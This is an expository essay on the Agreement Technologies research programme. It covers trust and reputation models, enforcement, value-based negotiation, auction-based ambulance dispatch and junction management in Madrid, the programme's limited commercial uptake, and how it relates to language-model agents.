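Marta's agent and the dealer's agent sign an agreement for 180 euros with delivery the next day. The enactment of the agreement is what the dealer actually does after signing. Sierra and Debenham base trust on how far expected enactments differ from ideal ones, and measure the difference with information theory.

Marta's agent keeps two sets of probabilities. One describes how an ideal partner would behave under this agreement, and the other how it expects this dealer to behave. Trust is

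trust = 1 − Σ ideal(x) × log₂(ideal(x) / expected(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *x*. The sum is the relative entropy of the two sets. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart, so an agent that expects the ideal has a trust of 1.

Allowing for traffic, Marta's agent takes the ideal to be 0.9 for on time and 0.1 for late. It expects 0.6 and 0.4 from this dealer. The sum is

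0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.53 − 0.20 = 0.33,

which gives a trust of about 0.67. The machine then arrives a day late. If the agent now expects 0.5 and 0.5, its trust falls to about 0.47.

The model shifts expectations towards what happened and otherwise changes them as little as possible. As evidence ages, expectations drift back towards what the agent would assume about a stranger, so a single bad experience loses its influence over time. The model also uses the agents' ontology to determine how far an experience applies to other kinds of agreement. A late washing machine delivery should affect expectations about a fridge delivery more than those about a repair. Sierra and colleagues had listed this link between past and new agreements as an open challenge.

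The formula's result is not a probability and can fall below zero. A dealer whom the agent expects to be late nine times in ten gets about −1.54. The formula also gives a lower value to a dealer expected to beat the ideal. If the agent expects a dealer to be on time 99% of the time, trust comes to 0.79, because the formula measures any difference from the ideal, not only differences for the worse. Another of Sierra and Debenham's measures avoids this by adding up the probabilities of the outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent is to prefer that outcome to what the dealer promised.

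### Reports from other buyers

Before the first delivery, Marta's agent had no experience of the dealer, so it could rely only on his reputation, meaning what other agents report about him. Sierra and colleagues see this as the main use of reputation, since without it nobody would sign a first agreement with a newcomer. As an agent gains its own experience, it can give the reports less weight.

Reports may be false. Cryptography can prove which agent signed a review, but not that the agent bought anything or told the truth about it. An agent may lie to help a friend, so Sierra and colleagues want trust models to take account of social ties.

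Jose Such's chapter in *Agreement Technologies* is about attacks of this kind. A dealer with a bad reputation can return under a new name, or invent a dozen customers to praise him. Several dealers can collude to praise each other. Some attacks need no false reports. A dealer can earn a good record on cheap kettles and then cheat on an expensive oven, or cheat many buyers quickly before his rating falls. He can also treat most customers well and a few badly, so that his average rating stays high.

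A market can make some of these tricks harder by accepting reviews only from recorded buyers or by charging for new identities, though the charge also keeps out honest newcomers. Koster and his colleagues instead have agents explain their ratings. If a neighbour's agent rates the dealer badly because he was rude on the phone, Marta's agent, which rates dealers on punctuality, can ignore that rating.

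### Enforce the promise or trust the dealer?

Marta's purchase illustrates Ossowski's trade-off between enforcement and trust. Suppose each late delivery costs her 30 euros in launderette bills and lost time. With a dealer who is late half the time, she can expect to lose 15 euros per delivery. If a penalty clause cut the risk to one in ten, her expected loss would fall to 3 euros, so the clause would be worth up to 12 euros to her. With a dealer who is already late only one time in ten, the clause could save her 3 euros at most.

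Somebody also has to record arrival times, hold the money and hear disputes, and policing every delivery equally would waste money on the most reliable dealers. Judging by the figures, the money is better spent on partners who have not yet earned trust and on promises that are expensive to break.

Enforcement does not fully replace trust, since Marta still has to trust whoever holds the money. Rino Falcone, Cristiano Castelfranchi and their co-authors argue in the 2013 volume that enforcement and trust can also support each other, because the records from monitoring norms give agents evidence about whom to trust. However, a dealer who delivers on time under threat of a fine may not do so without it, and agents cannot tell this from records of deliveries made under that threat.

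### Bargaining over values

Marta and the dealer wanted different prices and days, and they can compromise on both in a contract. Sierra (2026) considers a negotiation in which the parties also hold different values. A university and a company are negotiating a research collaboration, and the university's agent has the value-aware architecture described earlier. The university cares about open access to knowledge and academic independence.

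The agent notices that the company keeps insisting on confidentiality clauses. It infers that the company values intellectual property, which conflicts with open access, so it looks for a broader value that both sides share and settles on innovation. It then searches for proposals that serve the university's values and partly respect the company's, even at some financial cost to the university. It offers an embargo, under which the results stay confidential for 12 months and then become open to all. The agent argues that this will speed up innovation and so benefit both parties.

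The embargo is a trade-off like Marta's, but in months of secrecy instead of euros. Both the offer and the reason given for it depend on the inference that the company values innovation. The company might instead insist on confidentiality because of a promise to another client, in which case 12 months could be too short regardless of its views on innovation. The offer also does nothing obvious for academic independence, the university's other value.

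An agent could also use this ability for less friendly ends. Sierra suggests that if an agent sees its counterpart respond well to appeals to loyalty, it could make more proposals that stress loyalty. Salesmen do much the same. The counterpart may not know that the agent is doing this.

Sierra presents the contract as an illustration, not an experiment. Only the university's agent infers anything, and the example ends when that agent makes its offer, before the company replies.

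## What was built and how far it was taken up

In March 2012 Sierra's institute invited companies to the World Trade Center in Barcelona to see what the programme could offer them. According to Casadomo, a Spanish trade news site, the institute was developing five prototypes with outside partners. One was the water market mWater. The others were:

- an agent that bargains for the seller on an online art market, with a recommended opening price for the work;
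- software that takes over part of the moderation on Fanscup, a network where football supporters discuss their clubs;
- a tool that helps a company form and manage alliances with its suppliers;
- a system that dispatches ambulances for SUMMA112, Madrid's emergency medical service.

The art seller is closest to the programme's central case, since it bargains with strangers on a person's behalf. The ambulance system is the easiest to judge, because SUMMA112 supplied records of real emergencies.

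### Dispatching ambulances in Madrid

Casadomo described software that, if a German tourist had a heart attack, would interpret his call, translate it into Spanish, send a suitable ambulance, find the hospital that could treat him soonest and alert its staff. Of these tasks, the published system only gets an ambulance to the patient. Casadomo credited the Barcelona institute with the work, but *Dynamic Coordination of Ambulances for Emergency Medical Assistance Services* (2014) is by Billhardt, Lujak and colleagues at Rey Juan Carlos University and at SUMMA112 itself. The Spanish Agreement Technologies grant paid for part of their research.

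SUMMA112 dealt with the most severe patients in the order they called. It sent each one the nearest free ambulance and did not normally reassign ambulances afterwards. This can make patients wait longer than necessary. Suppose ambulance A is 6 minutes from Luis and ambulance B is 8 minutes away, so A sets off. Carmen calls a moment later, when A is 5 minutes from her and B is 15. Under the fixed rule, B goes to Carmen, and the two patients wait a total of 21 minutes. Sending A to Carmen and B to Luis instead would reduce the total to 13.

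The software finds such swaps with an auction algorithm by the mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas. The program bids on behalf of each patient, and the currency is minutes. An ambulance's cost to a patient is its travel time plus its current price, which starts at zero. Each patient bids for the cheapest ambulance:

bid = cost of second cheapest − cost of cheapest + ε.

Here ε is a small number, say 0.1, that guarantees the auction will end. Luis bids 8 − 6 + 0.1 = 2.1 for A, and Carmen bids 15 − 5 + 0.1 = 10.1. Carmen gets A, and its price rises to 10.1. A would now cost Luis 16.1 and B would cost him 8, so he bids for B and gets it. The program runs a new auction whenever a patient calls or an ambulance becomes free.

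A separate mechanism moves idle ambulances to where the next patients are likely to be. The program divides the region so that every point belongs to the nearest idle ambulance. It then moves each ambulance to the centre of its area, weighted by the expected number of emergencies. If three quarters of an area's expected emergencies are in one town and a quarter are in another 12 kilometres away, the ambulance should wait 3 kilometres from the first town. Moving the ambulances changes the areas, so the program repeats the calculation 50 times before it gives the crews their positions.

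Billhardt and colleagues tested both mechanisms in a simulation of ten days from 2009, with 1,609 severe patients and 29 ambulances. The average time to reach a patient fell by 15.8%, from 11 minutes 45 seconds to 9 minutes 54 seconds. SUMMA112's managers considered a reduction of this size very significant. The share of patients reached within 14 minutes rose from 72.3% to 84.3%.

Nearly all of the gain came from moving idle ambulances, which on its own cut the average wait to 10 minutes 4 seconds. The auction changed the arrival time for only 168 of the 1,609 patients. Ambulances reached those 168 an average of 1 minute 16 seconds sooner, which is about 8 seconds when averaged over all patients. One patient waited 33 minutes instead of 14 because the auction had just sent a nearby ambulance elsewhere. The auction matters more when the service is overloaded. When the team packed four days'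 patients into one day, the auction cut the average wait by 5 minutes 33 seconds.

The better positions required each ambulance to drive about 300 kilometres a day instead of 96. The test also made the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were, because the team estimated where emergencies would occur from records for the whole of 2009, including the ten test days. The effect is probably small, since each test day was only one of about 52 days used for its forecast.

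The ambulance work is a weak test of the programme's central idea, however good its results, because all the ambulances belong to one service and share one goal. No ambulance can refuse a patient or break a promise, so the system needs neither norms nor trust. Billhardt and colleagues chose the auction partly because ambulances could one day run it without a control centre, but did not test that arrangement.

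### Auctioning the right to cross a junction

Road junctions are closer to an open system, because the cars belong to different people who all want to go first. Vasirani and Ossowski (2014), in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, imagined a city in which software drives every car. They started from a scheme by Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone that replaces traffic lights with reservations. In that scheme, a program called the junction manager gives each slot to the first car that asks for it. Vasirani and Ossowski's manager sells the slots instead:

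1. As a car approaches, its agent tells the manager when it will arrive, how fast, in which lane and where it will turn. It adds a bid.
2. The manager simulates the car's path and works out which squares of the junction the car needs at which moments.
3. The manager collects bids for one second. It then spends another second looking for the set of bids that do not conflict and have the highest total.
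4. It confirms the winners and rejects the other cars, which slow down and bid again.
5. If a car at the edge of the junction loses, the manager ignores requests from further back in its lane, so that richer drivers behind cannot block it for ever.

Suppose a car turning left bids 300 cents, and three cars going straight across its path bid 80 cents each. The left turn wins because 300 is more than their combined 240, so three cars wait for one to pass. In the simulation of a single junction, high bidders had about 30% less delay than low bidders. But when traffic was heavy, the average delay was longer than under first come, first served.

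Winners pay what they bid, so drivers have a reason to bid less than the slot is worth to them. The known remedy for auctions of this kind takes too long to compute at a junction. Vasirani and Ossowski argue that underbidding only reduces the auctioneer's revenue. That holds if everyone underbids to the same degree. Otherwise the slot can go to a driver who values it less than a losing bidder does, which defeats the purpose of the auction.

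To bring average delays down, they gave each junction a minimum price that rises with demand:

new price = price + price × (demand − supply) / supply.

If a junction will serve 20 cars from one road, 25 drivers want to cross and the price is 40 cents, the new price is 40 + 40 × 5/20 = 50 cents. Some drivers then choose another route. Vasirani and Ossowski say prices start at zero, but the formula as written can never raise a price from zero, so their program presumably used a small positive value.

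A test of the combined system used a simplified map of Madrid's main roads, with more than 11,000 cars setting out within 50 minutes. On 30 of the 42 routes, the average journey was shorter than under first come, first served. On one busy route the time fell from 56 minutes to 22, while on a quieter one it rose from about 10 minutes to 12.5. Drivers who bid between 150 and 200 cents had about half the delay of those who bid less than 50.

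The comparison favours the market, however, because in the version without prices every driver took the route that would be shortest on empty roads, even if it was jammed. Ordinary navigation software that reports congestion might have produced much of the same gain. Adding the auction to the prices let people pay to go faster, but made the average journey slightly longer than with prices alone.

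In 2014 Vasirani and Ossowski discussed fairness only in a footnote, suggesting that rich drivers would at least contribute more to the upkeep of the roads. Ossowski returned to the question with Billhardt, Fernández and another colleague in *Autonomía basada en valores* ("Value-based autonomy", 2026), which checked the scheme against Spanish law. Electronic auctions are legal, and a private operator could run the junctions for profit under a public concession. But Spain does not allow driverless cars, and its traffic law does not provide for junction managers. The authorities may set a maximum price, but the scheme has none. Roads are also public property, so drivers must be able to use them free of charge.

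They propose letting a car through free once it has waited a certain time, and they believe the system would remain efficient, but they report no simulation of this change. The free pass would satisfy the law, but people who cannot pay would still have to wait. A price cap could also weaken the scheme when it is most useful, because high prices steer drivers away from a crowded junction.

Their first ethical doubt is about selling access to a basic public service. Somebody must also be liable when the system fails, and data on people's journeys need protection. Ambulances and fire engines must have priority regardless of bids, and buses or disabled drivers might deserve some preference. A better auction would settle only the question of priority for certain vehicles.

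### Forecasts and uptake

Botti Navarro admitted at the end of his 2010 talk that agents and agreement technologies had not become mainstream in the way that object-oriented programming, the style behind languages such as Java, had. Most companies that used agents were early adopters. He listed applications including control systems in steel works, network management for utilities, military training and delivery planning. In most of these, one organisation can control all the agents. Automated trading in online markets was the clearest exception.

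Wooldridge was also cautious, writing in his July 2012 foreword to *Agreement Technologies* that researchers were "still quite some way" from computers with human social skills. That October, the European network's workshops grew into the First International Conference on Agreement Technologies, held in Dubrovnik.

The forecasts at the Barcelona event were more confident. Casadomo reported that electronic negotiation, intelligent coordination and reputation systems should start to become established within two to five years, or by 2017. Sierra expected that in about ten years there would be applications for group purchasing, virtual worlds, designing virtual communities and setting up collaborative projects.

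Products of most of these kinds exist, but some are older than the forecasts. Buyers and sellers on eBay had rated each other since the 1990s, and Groupon, which sold discounts to groups of shoppers, was a listed company by 2012. Neither depended on agents that negotiate. An eBay rating summarises what people report, with no model of what an ideal seller would have done. Sierra was right that people would want such services, but their success is not evidence that companies took up the programme's methods.

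There is little sign that companies adopted the programme's work. Botti urges developers to adopt it in *Agentic AI y Multiagentic* (2026) but names no commercial success, though he would have good reason to mention one. Emergency dispatch services also seem to have been slow to adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review of published research, includes five studies of AI support for dispatch decisions. Three developed models and tested them on past records, and only one was a randomised trial. Such a review can miss systems that ambulance services use but haven't published anything about.

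Researchers kept using the ideas. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2018) applied them to transport, energy grids and public participation in government. Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues describe a delivery scheme in which people carry parcels on journeys they are making anyway. If a courier's agent predicts a late delivery, it requests help from a coordinating agent. The coordinator offers the parcel to another courier nearby, and the parcel changes hands only if both couriers agree. In simulations this worked even when every agent followed only its own interests. The scheme fits the programme's idea of an agreement better than the ambulance auction does, because each courier can refuse.

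### Are builders of language-model agents reinventing the wheel?

Since 2023, developers have built many agents that run on language models. They often call this work "agentic AI", and some call a system with several such agents "multiagentic". Botti (2025) objects in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that these are new names for agents and multi-agent systems, which researchers defined in the 1990s. By 2010, he writes, the problems of coordinating many agents were "already actively studied and partially solved".

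Botti is right that the term "agentic agent" is redundant, but this does not show that the old methods would improve the new systems, which is his more important claim. He supports that claim with several examples. Language-model agents sometimes get stuck asking each other questions, and he thinks that game theory and older work on coordination could explain why. A company might build a sales team from three agents, one to find customers, one to write to them and one to arrange calls. Its developers would then have to divide and schedule the work, and algorithms for this already exist. Systems open to outsiders' agents will also need norms and the other agreement technologies.

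These are plausible suggestions, but Botti reports no experiment in which a team of language-model agents did better with the older methods than without them. Some of his parallels are also loose. For example, he compares the new agents to a classic design in which an agent has beliefs, desires and intentions, with the prompt supplying the desires and the series of actions that the model generates supplying the intentions. In the classic design, however, an intention is an explicit record that a programmer can inspect, and the agent keeps to it until it reaches the goal, finds the goal impossible or replaces it with a more urgent one. There is no guarantee that a language-model agent will keep to its series of actions in this way.

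The argument against Botti is that language models remove much of the work older methods required, and he concedes a good deal of this. A classic agent had only the plans its programmers gave it, whereas a language model can break a new instruction into steps and write the code to carry them out. Older agents also had trouble acquiring knowledge. Botti accepts that agents can talk to each other in ordinary language, at least in prototypes.

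In the example of Marta's van, the programme needed two ontologies to clear up the misunderstanding about "day", and somebody first had to write them. An agent that runs on a language model could instead ask, "Can she bring it back on Sunday morning?" This would save the most work at the scale of the web, where the programme had no automatic way to align ontologies. But nothing requires the agent to ask. If both sides think they know what a day is, they can still sign an agreement that they understand differently, and there may be no formal definition to settle the dispute.

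The game of Diplomacy gives some evidence for each side. General-purpose models can negotiate in it without special training, which suggests that agents do not need special languages for bargaining. But while players can say anything to each other, the rules fix who may play, which orders are legal and what each order does, much as an electronic institution fixes the moves in an auction. The players did not have to agree on these rules, whereas agents in an open market would need someone to provide them.

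The parts of the programme that treat agents as black boxes, such as governors and trust measures, should therefore carry over best. Suppose the hire firm's agent persuades Marta's agent to pay a deposit of 500 euros. A governor that enforces the limit of 200 would block the payment, however good the arguments were.

A simple check can find the deposit only if it appears as a number in a known place. If the agents agree in prose that Marta will pay 200 euros now and 300 as a "cleaning guarantee", the check will miss it. Botti expects developers to rediscover the need for structured messages as their systems grow, mainly to avoid misunderstandings and long-winded exchanges. Enforcement is probably a stronger reason. Agents could bargain in ordinary language but be required to record the final terms in a fixed form that software can check.

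Botti discusses two open standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed to connect AI systems to data and tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents on different platforms communicate and work together. He welcomes both as progress but says that further standards should build on existing multi-agent research. He also sees a resemblance between Agora, a 2024 research protocol for networks of language models, and the agent languages of the 1990s. Those languages, which predate the Agreement Technologies programme, marked each message as a question, a statement or a proposal. Botti does not trace any part of MCP or A2A to the programme. As he describes them, the two standards deal with connection and communication, so Marta's agent could use them to reach the hire firm but would still need another way to judge whether the firm keeps its promises.
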